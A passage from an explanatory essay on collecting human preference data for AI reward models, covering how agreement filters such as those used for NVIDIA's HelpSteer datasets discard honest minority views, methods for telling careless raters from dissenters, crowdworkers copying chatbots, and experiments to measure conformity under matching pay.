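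Raters would also lose work. At the 35% setting, 68 of the 87 raters still active had some assignments cancelled, and nine lost more than half. Liao and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor how much work raters lose. They also note that answers that disagree with the majority can be useful, but for their purposes they treat the majority label as correct.

### How NVIDIA filters preference data

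The chipmaker NVIDIA has described in unusual detail how it filters preference data. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in its series, about 200 raters in the United States scored answers, with one rater per answer.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a much stricter process. About 1,000 raters hired through Scale AI scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Each answer went to at least three raters, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. NVIDIA and Scale AI kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. Scale AI also removed work by raters it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others, much like the cutoff in the earlier example. NVIDIA then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores were too far apart. Altogether, the companies excluded about half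 of all annotations.

Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after NVIDIA improved the process, and to 0.791 after the final filter. (This kappa is weighted to penalise large differences in score more than small ones.) Some of the first increase may be a real gain in quality, since NVIDIA had also clarified its guidelines, such as how to score helpfulness when a user's instructions are unclear.

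For the follow-up dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. NVIDIA kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. It would drop a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, because the closest three ratings (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. This filter raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. NVIDIA then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, and kappa reached 0.878.

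No rater changed an answer between the first kappa and the last. NVIDIA regards the final kappa as a sign of reliable data, but keeping only the three closest ratings raises agreement whether the discarded ratings were careless or sincere.

The rule would treat dissent on the grieving user's pair inconsistently, depending on how many people rate it. Suppose every rater calls the answer they prefer "better", which scores −2 if they prefer A and 2 if they prefer B. If three people rate the pair and one disagrees with the other two, the ratings are four points apart and NVIDIA drops the pair. If five people rate it, at least three must agree, so NVIDIA keeps three matching ratings and discards any that disagree.

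| Raters per pair | Pair dropped | Kept as a unanimous win for A | Kept as a unanimous win for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 4 | 26% | 65% | 8% |
| 5 | 0% | 84% | 16% |

However many people rate the pair, it is either dropped or appears unanimous. Asking more people makes this false unanimity more common, because three who agree are easier to find.

The following year, NVIDIA used the same rule for a larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It recruited much more widely than before, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. It excluded pairs with large disagreements, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. The finished dataset had a kappa of 0.890, which NVIDIA credits to its choice of raters, its quality control and the filtering. The published figures don't show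 how much each contributed.

### What the disagreements were about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), some of whom work at NVIDIA, released the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, including those NVIDIA's filter had removed. They also released the individual ratings for MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences.

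The researchers read samples of these disagreements and classified the likely causes, often more than one for each pair. In HelpSteer2, the length of the answers contributed to 44% of cases, formatting to 32%, differences in taste on tasks such as creative writing to 22%, and prompts with several valid readings also to 22%. Errors in the answers contributed to 24%, for instance when one rater may have missed a mistake that another spotted. In MultiPref, raters also often disagreed about whether or how a chatbot should refuse a request.

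Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in outlook rather than rater error. They inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without interviewing the raters, and agreed with each other only moderately on the full set of causes (kappa just under 0.6). Even if their conclusion is only roughly right, it is hard to reconcile with a filter that treats large disagreements mainly as a fault in the data. Enough disagreements involved errors to justify checking disputed pairs, but not to justify deleting them all unread.

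### Why filtering can help minorities

Keeping every answer doesn't necessarily help the minority. If 100 coin-flippers join the 200 careful raters of the grieving user's pair, A gets 190 votes and B gets 110. B looks more popular than it is, but 50 of its votes come from people who didn't read the answers. With a minority of 5%, B would get 10 sincere votes and 50 random ones, so a researcher who wanted to find out what the sincere voters had in common would mostly be studying coin-flippers.

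Careless work also hides differences between groups. If 60% of religious raters and 15% of secular raters sincerely prefer B, the gap is 45 percentage points. If a third of each group flips a coin instead, the gap shrinks to 30 points, which a researcher might miss in a small sample.

NVIDIA's results suggest that a carefully filtered dataset can also be very useful for training reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same base model on several datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of tasks in which one answer counts as better. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for Open Assistant, 73.9% for Anthropic's 2022 data and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer. NVIDIA says that Anthropic's dataset is at least ten times as large as HelpSteer2.

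The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because HelpSteer2 also had newer answers, different prompts and more raters per answer. RewardBench also can't measure how well a reward model represents people who disagree with the benchmark's fixed answers. But much of what users want from a chatbot does have a right answer. In the finished HelpSteer2 dataset, scores for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. Removing disputed samples may have raised the correlation, but it still suggests that raters mostly rewarded getting the facts right. When a question has a right answer, a lone dissenter is more likely to have made a mistake than to hold a neglected value.

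Requesters can get most of the benefit of filtering by marking suspect answers instead of deleting them. One team can then train on the strictly filtered data, and another can check whether the filter removed a particular kind of rater or question.

### How many people to ask

Keeping every vote helps little if each item has only three. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe work at Google on how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They simulated thousands of combinations using real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjective qualities, and checked how reliably each combination distinguished two AI models.

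The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and more than ten were often needed to reflect the range of human opinion. Adding items was generally better for measuring how often a model matches the majority, while adding raters per item was better for capturing the range of opinion. With the right split between items and raters per item, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

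*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each person's tendency to answer similarly across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a chatbot safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

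All three studies are about testing models, not training them, so their numbers don't transfer directly to preference datasets. A developer training a reward model may learn more from 10,000 pairs with three votes each than from 300 pairs with 100 votes each, as long as they keep the votes separate and can tell which ones came from the same person.

### Datasets and models that keep disagreement

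Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish several levels of detail at which requesters release labels. Some requesters publish only the merged label, some the share of votes for each option, and some every vote with an anonymous code for the rater. A few add details such as the rater's age or ethnicity. If the vote shares show that 30% of raters preferred B on several items, readers need the rater codes to tell whether they were the same raters each time, and the background details to tell who they were. Those details can put raters' privacy at risk, so Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend including them only when requesters can do so responsibly.

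Some preference datasets have moved in this direction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for releasing individual preferences, notes that HelpSteer2 at first provided only average scores but now includes each rater's. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang et al., February 2026) goes further. It has 233,319 comparisons, many raters judged several conversations, and at least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. With ten raters, a view held by 30% of people has a 97% chance of getting at least one vote, compared with 66% with three raters.

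A developer then has to train a model that can use the separate votes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained one language model with a separate output for each rater, so that it learned to predict how each person would label a text. Across seven tasks on hate speech and emotions, it predicted the majority's label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. It also gave a better indication of which texts people would disagree about, which could help a moderation system decide when to ask a human.

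Giving a model a separate output for each rater scales poorly to thousands of raters, many of whom have labelled only a few items. Belay and colleagues instead calculate kappa for each pair of raters, group those who tend to agree, and take a majority vote within each group. In one dataset, this sorted 11 raters of Nigerian Pidgin texts into groups of three, three and five. The approach uses agreement to find minority viewpoints that a cutoff would remove. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, it generally predicted labels better than training on majority votes or modelling every rater separately. But Belay and colleagues scored the predictions against the overall majority's labels, so the result doesn't show how well the model represents the smaller groups.

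Keeping individual votes may not be enough for reward models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained standard reward models on merged labels and on individual votes. Even with individual votes, the models favoured one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and these were considerably better at recognising divisive pairs. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of raters who prefer each answer instead of a single winner. Most comparisons in one of its source datasets had only one rater, so the paper uses only the small part with at least two.

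A developer who knows that a pair is divisive still has to decide what the chatbot should do. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer make that choice openly. Its model predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example equal numbers of men and women, and the system fills the seats with suitable raters and combines their predicted judgments.

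When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge toxic comments, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. This changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The verdicts are estimates of what these jurors would say, because a model predicts each juror's response. Its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction.

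For questions about grief, a developer could reserve some jury seats for religious raters. The developer would have to defend the number of seats, whereas in a majority vote the share of religious raters depends on who signed up for the work. But the system can only seat people whose ratings are in the dataset, so if a 65% cutoff has already removed the 60 B-raters, the developer can't put any of them on the jury.

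## Telling careless work, honest dissent and conformity apart

A requester who wants to remove careless raters but keep the 60 B-raters has to measure care without comparing raters with the majority. The requester can compare a rater's answers with their own earlier answers, with facts about the text, with their written reasons, or with the answers of like-minded people. These checks can separate careless work from honest dissent, but they miss conformity. A B-rater who reads both replies to the grieving user and then reports A looks like a careful A-rater. To detect conformity, the requester has to see how the rater answers when the incentives change.

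### Repeated pairs

The simplest check is to show a rater the same pair again after a few days, with the two answers in the opposite order. Honest raters should choose the same answer both times, whether they prefer the religious one or the secular one. A rater who chooses at random will match their earlier choice half the time, and one who always clicks on the left-hand answer will pick the other answer the second time.

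Requesters more often have an expert judge some of the rater's pairs and count how often the two agree. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compared the two methods. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest, so that

rate of matching an expert = 1/2 + ηc/2

rate of matching oneself = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ allows for careful raters changing their minds, so a rater who is always careful contradicts themselves on δ/2 of the repeats. The number c is high when the pairs are clear-cut and the expert shares the raters' tastes. If careful raters choose A with probability p and the expert chooses it with probability q, then c for that pair is 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2). If every pair were like the grieving user's and the expert had typical tastes, p and q would both be 0.7 and c would be only 0.16.

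Suppose a requester wants to distinguish raters who read every pair from raters who read only 80% of them. The table assumes that all the pairs split 70/30, and that the requester wants to flag only 5% of the careful raters by mistake while catching 80% of those who skip pairs.

| Check | Match rate if the rater reads every pair | If the rater reads 80% | Pairs needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
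| Expert judges the same pairs | 58% | 56.4% | about 5,900 |
| Repeats, if careful people match themselves 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | about 50 |
| Repeats, if careful people match themselves 68% of the time | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,060 |

Real pairs are often clearer than this. Liu and colleagues estimated that even the best possible expert check would need 100 to 500 pairs per rater on three preference datasets. It would need far fewer on a fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to redo a few hundred, and the company could just as well pay the expert to label the pairs. The expert's own tastes also affect the score, as they do with gold questions.

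How well repeated items detect careless work depends on how often careful people give the same answer twice, which may be less often than one would hope. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people recruited through Prolific compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer on 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs that gap could be due to chance. A second verdict of "about the same" counted as a change, so the rate would probably have been higher with only two options. If 68% is typical of careful people, repeats are useless for detecting small lapses, but about 45 of them can still expose someone who chooses between the two answers at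 random on every pair.

People seem more consistent when the question is easier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. A requester can make this check more reliable by repeating pairs on which the rater first expressed a strong preference. Before setting a pass mark, it should measure how often a trusted group of careful raters, including some with minority tastes, give the same answer twice.

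### Shortcuts that pass a consistency check

Liu and colleagues assume that careless raters choose at random, but a careless rater who always picks the longer answer scores 100% for consistency on repeated pairs, which is higher than people who stop to think.

Raters who prefer long answers aren't necessarily careless. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several projects in which raters tended to choose the longer answer, and careful people may do so because it contains more. But *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models in Chinese, found that raters leaned towards the longer answer when the gap in length was moderate and towards the shorter one when it was very large.

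A requester can estimate how much length affects raters' choices by changing which answer is longer. In the original data for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was almost always the one meant to be better, and raters preferred it 66.9% of the time. Twelve of them then returned to judge the better answers against new, longer versions of the weaker ones. From 300 such judgments, the researchers estimated that length accounted for between 6 and 21 percentage points of the preference. They could not separate a bias toward length from a preference for substance, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer can change its quality.

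The pattern can be much clearer in a single rater's choices. A careful rater who chooses the longer answer 60% of the time has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of choosing it on 20 unrelated pairs in a row. A rater who does this, and who changes their choice whenever the requester makes the other answer longer, is almost certainly choosing by length.

Questions with factual answers reveal other shortcuts. The similarity raters also saw some pairs of identical answers, and gave them the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. A preference task that allows ties can include identical pairs too, since a rater who calls one of two identical answers much better has not read them. Like the question about which reply mentions faith, this check does not depend on taste.

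### Predicting a rater's labels

Repeated pairs require extra work. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) instead estimated consistency from labels that raters had already given. They reasoned that a rater whose judgments follow a pattern should be easy to predict. For each rater, they gave a language model ten social media comments with the rater's labels (offensive or non-offensive) and asked it to predict the rest of that rater's labels.

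They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the model's "offensive" labels that matched the rater's with the share of the rater's "offensive" labels that the model predicted. They removed raters who scored below a cutoff, then merged the remaining labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents. A Republican whose labels followed a pattern could therefore stay in even if most other raters disagreed.

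With a cutoff of 0.45, the ARTICLE filter dropped about 30% of raters as inconsistent from a sample of 20,000 comments and about 45% from a set of 2,338 YouTube comments. The same language model then predicted each political group's merged labels after filtering with ARTICLE or with CrowdTruth, an older method that scores raters by how well they agree with others. On the YouTube comments, F1 for Republicans was 0.605 after ARTICLE and 0.435 after CrowdTruth. The gain was much smaller on the larger dataset (0.671 against 0.642), where the two filters kept about the same share of raters.

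This comparison favours ARTICLE because the same model selected which raters to remove and then predicted the labels of the rest. Its predictions should improve even if some of the removed raters were careful but held views it could not predict.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the choice of model mattered. For each model, they took the half of the raters who were hardest to predict. They then compared two models by dividing the number of raters in both halves by the number in at least one. On the larger dataset, this overlap was 0.60, whereas two halves picked at random would give about 0.33. The scores therefore reflect something about the raters and not just the model used, although different language models may all be poor at predicting unusual opinions.

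One of their examples of inconsistency is doubtful. A rater labelled a comment offensive when it agreed that the government should not control abortion, but labelled another non-offensive when it made the same point while insulting religious opponents. However, the first comment also expressed some disapproval of abortion and called the rioting ridiculous, so a strong supporter of abortion rights could consistently give both labels.

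Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ARTICLE lacks a robust way to tell justified disagreement from inconsistency, and that it is less reliable for raters who provided few labels. In the larger dataset, raters labelled comments in sets of 20, so the score of a rater who did one set is based on ten predictions. They tested the method only on offensive speech. On preference data, a rater who always picks the longer answer could be among the easiest to predict. A low score alone doesn't justify removing a rater, but it is a good reason to send them some repeated pairs.

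### Written reasons

If raters explain their labels, the requester can judge their reasons as well as the labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters label 500 pairs of statements according to whether one statement followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The raters wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reasons for it.

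Raters stood by 88.6% of their reasons, and most of their colleagues accepted 82.8%. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the reasons raters stood by, so the raters had corrected many mistakes but still disagreed a good deal. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers used colleagues' verdicts instead, but that method relies on majority opinion again, and the majority can be wrong. In one text, a newspaper insert could cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and a rater thought this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. The rater later rejected that reason, but two of the three colleagues accepted it.

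For preference data, a reviewer should judge only whether the rater's reason fits the two answers. Suppose Answer B is religious. A rater who chooses it and writes that prayer helped them after a parent's death has plainly read it, whether or not the reviewer shares the sentiment. A rater who praises its practical advice, when it contains none, probably hasn't read it.

The procedure is time-consuming. Each of the four raters spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. A requester could reduce this time by asking for reasons only on a sample of contested pairs.

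Raters can also sort their own disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters marked each disagreement as an error, a subjective difference or a case in which both answers were right. Many apparent disagreements fell into the last group, and raters called most of the rest subjective. This method works only if raters can admit a mistake without losing pay. Otherwise, they have a strong incentive to label their errors as subjective differences.

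### Agreement among like-minded raters

Requesters can still use agreement if they compare each rater with people likely to share that rater's views. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a statistical model in which each group of raters has its own right answer to each item. The model estimates how often a rater gives their group's answer and how often they answer without regard to it. A religious rater who chooses the religious reply would match their group's answer even if secular raters outvoted them.

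To test it, they simulated 150 raters, about 20% of them in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They had set how careful each simulated rater was, so they could check the method's estimates of care. Estimated and actual care correlated at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model that assumes one right answer for everyone. The method recovered the minority's answers less accurately than the majority's, mainly because too few minority raters saw each item. With five raters drawn at random from such a pool, 33% of items have no minority rater, and another 41% have only one, who has nobody like-minded to agree with.

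The results also depend on how the requester groups raters. Asking raters about their religion or politics is easy, but *Who and What?* (2026) found that individual differences may explain much of the variation in labels on some items. If the requester groups raters by religion, a religious rater who prefers secular condolences would look careless compared with the rest of the group.

Grouping raters by their past answers avoids this. It is feasible if some raters reliably judge alike. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found this in a case study, where certain pairs of raters consistently agreed and others consistently diverged. But raters who always choose the longer answer would also form a very tight group, so the requester needs to change which answer is longer in some pairs before trusting the groups.

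### Chatbots as a source of false agreement

Raters who ask a chatbot for the answer can get past most of these checks. A chatbot will often give the same answer when asked again, can identify which reply mentions faith, and can write plausible reasons. Raters who use the same chatbot will also agree with each other. If 50 people who copy A from a chatbot join the 200 careful raters, A has 190 votes and B has 60. B's share falls from 30% to 24%, although every careful rater answered honestly. A filter based on the majority would keep the copiers and drop the B-raters.

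On 22 September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI to do their work. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, one of whom said that "tons" had been caught among thousands of workers. The article gives no count. Mercor, which had employed two of his sources, told him it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

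One document told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead of using AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. It also told them not to say why they suspected someone, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This is understandable, but an honest contractor who isn't told the reasons will find it hard to answer the charge.

Reviewers looked for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Researchers rely on similar signs. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written answers, 28 mentioned an AI-like style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. But preference data can consist only of clicks on A or B, with no writing to examine. The requester is then left with timing, which a cheat can fake by waiting before each click.

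Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Someone who always picked the worst answer would pass every check that shows the same pair twice, but would fail a question that asks which of two answers gets a sum right.

Asking workers not to use chatbots and making chatbots harder to use can reduce their use somewhat. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asked 720 people on Prolific to summarise a text. Showing the text as an image and telling people not to use a chatbot cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Images are probably less of an obstacle now that chatbots read them easily. Asking people afterwards whether they used a chatbot isn't enough either, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the strongest evidence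 against them admitted it.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a check that needs only the clicks. The requester has a chatbot answer the questions too, and then looks separately at those where it chose A and those where it chose B. Within each set,

score = rate of agreement on the same question − rate of agreement across different questions

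Suppose the chatbot chose A on every pair in a set, and that 90% of careful raters prefer A on half of the pairs and 50% prefer it on the other half. Two careful raters agree 66% of the time when their answers are for the same pair and 58% of the time when their answers are for different pairs. Their score is the difference, 0.08. A rater who copies the chatbot always answers A, which matches a careful rater's answer 70% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, so the copier scores zero.

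Zhang and colleagues tested the check on a preference dataset with 10,461 comparisons. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats, who either copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. When they picked one real rater and one cheat at random, the real rater had the higher score about 85% of the time. The figure was 65% when they ranked raters by plain agreement, and guessing would give 50%.

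The check works best when the requester uses the same chatbot as the cheats. With a different one, the copied answers often still resembled human answers considerably, which lets copiers score above zero. The five models in the study are now old, and real cheats may mix copied answers with their own. An honest rater whose judgments happen to match the chatbot's would also score close to zero, so a low score should lead the requester to investigate rather than dismiss the rater.

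Requesters sometimes encourage conformity themselves by showing raters AI suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 raters labelled excerpts from community conversations. Raters readily accepted suggested labels, which moved the overall mix of labels towards the model's. Those who saw suggestions did not work faster, and they failed the comprehension questions no more often than raters without suggestions, so those questions did not detect the shift. A requester who wants independent preferences should record them before showing any suggestion.

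### Signs of conformity

Researchers can look for conformity in existing data if they have each rater's answers in order, along with records of feedback, pay and removals. Three patterns suggest conformity, though each can also have other causes.

Dissent may fall as raters gain experience, especially after a rejection or a failed gold question. We would expect this if B-raters discover that their answers cost them money. But raters also learn the task, and those who misread the instructions will disagree less once they understand them. Dissenters may also have left, which lowers B's share without anyone changing an answer.

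Following the same raters over time rules out the effect of departures. The requester can separate learning from conformity by comparing questions of fact with questions of taste. Learning should mainly reduce errors of fact. If a rater makes no fewer factual errors after a rejection but stops choosing religious answers, conformity is the more likely explanation. Randomising when raters get feedback is better still, because the requester can then compare those who have had it with similar raters who haven't.

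Raters may also answer differently when they know they aren't being scored. After their labelling task, Schroeder and colleagues asked raters some questions about the experience, told them their answers would not reflect on their performance, and asked them to be honest. A requester could attach a similar notice to a random selection of contested pairs. If B gets 20% of the choices on scored pairs and 30% on unscored ones, some raters may be hiding a preference for B when they are scored.

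Answers may differ between scored and unscored pairs because people put less effort into unscored work, rather than because they feel less pressure to conform. If 30% of raters prefer B but half of all raters stop reading and flip a coin, B's share rises to 40%. A factual question after each unscored pair would show whether raters were still reading. Some raters won't believe the notice that a pair is unscored, so a small difference between scored and unscored pairs would understate the pressure to conform.

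A third sign of conformity is that raters' answers follow their predictions of others' answers more closely once they are paid for matching. To measure this, the requester asks raters for their own choices and then for the share of other raters they expect to choose A. Choices and predictions are normally somewhat linked even with flat pay, because people tend to think their own taste is common. More careful reading can also strengthen the link, because it brings both choices and predictions closer to the true majority.

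Asking the same raters about the same pair before and after the bonus begins helps distinguish conformity from uncertainty or inattention. If raters are only unsure or inattentive, about as many should switch from A to B as from B to A. If they are conforming, more should switch towards the answer they expect from others than away from it. The strongest evidence would come from raters who first chose A but wrongly expect most others to choose B. If they switch to B, they move away from the actual majority, which closer reading or learning the task would not easily explain.

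### The decisive test

To measure how much matching payments change answers, a requester has to assign raters at random to flat pay or matching pay. Both groups should judge the same contested pairs and earn about the same on average, so that the size of the payment doesn't explain any difference in their answers. For example, one group could earn 50 cents per pair, and the other 21 cents plus a 50-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen member of their group. If opinion splits 70/30 and everyone answers honestly, raters in the second group match 58% of the time and earn an average bonus of 29 cents, for a total of 50 cents per pair.

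If a share p₁ of raters choose B with flat pay and p₂ with matching pay, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power).

| Share choosing B with flat pay | With matching pay | Raters needed per group |
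|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | about 120 |
| 30% | 20% | about 290 |
| 30% | 25% | about 1,250 |

Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% therefore takes about 580 independent raters in all. Ten answers from one person give the requester much less information than one answer from each of ten people, because someone who prefers one religious reply will probably prefer the next one too. If the correlation between a rater's answers is 0.5, ten answers are worth about 1.8 independent ones, so a study that collects ten from each rater still needs about 160 raters per group.

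A fall in B's share would not prove conformity, because the matching bonus may have led coin-flippers to start reading. To separate the two effects, a third group could earn a bonus for correctly answering a factual question about the two replies, which rewards reading but gives them no reason to match anyone. If B gets 33% with flat pay, 30% with the reading bonus and 20% with the matching bonus, better reading accounts for about 3 points of the fall and the pressure to match for the other 10.

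A bonus for matching other raters also makes chatbots more tempting, since a rater who expects others to consult one can match them by doing the same. The study should therefore include contested pairs on which popular chatbots choose the less common answer. On those pairs, raters who conform to the crowd would move towards the more common answer, while raters who copy the chatbot would move towards the less common one.

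The requester needs fewer people if it already knows what they prefer. It could ask all of them about the contested pairs in a flat-paid survey, wait a few weeks, and then ask again, randomly assigning each person to flat pay or a matching bonus. Suppose that 20% of those who first chose B would choose A the second time even with flat pay, because their preference is weak or they make a mistake, and that the bonus leads a third of the rest to switch. The share who change from B to A would then be 20% with flat pay and 47% with the bonus. Detecting that difference takes about 45 people per group who first chose B, or about 150 people per group in the first survey if 30% of them choose B. Some participants may remember their first answer and stick to it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

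The requester should tell raters how they will be paid only after they have joined and been assigned to a group. Some B-raters may leave when they read the terms of the matching bonus, and unless the requester accounts for them, it will look as if raters changed their answers. The requester should report how many people left each group and what they had preferred in the first survey. After the study, it should pay the full bonus to everyone in the matching group, so that nobody loses money for answering honestly.

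If the study finds no difference, matching may still have a small effect, because with 290 raters per group the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. A 50-cent bonus is also milder pressure than a rejection or a ban. Rejecting honest work to see who gives in would be hard to justify. A requester could instead tell one group that raters who match others more often will be invited to the next project first, and then invite everyone.
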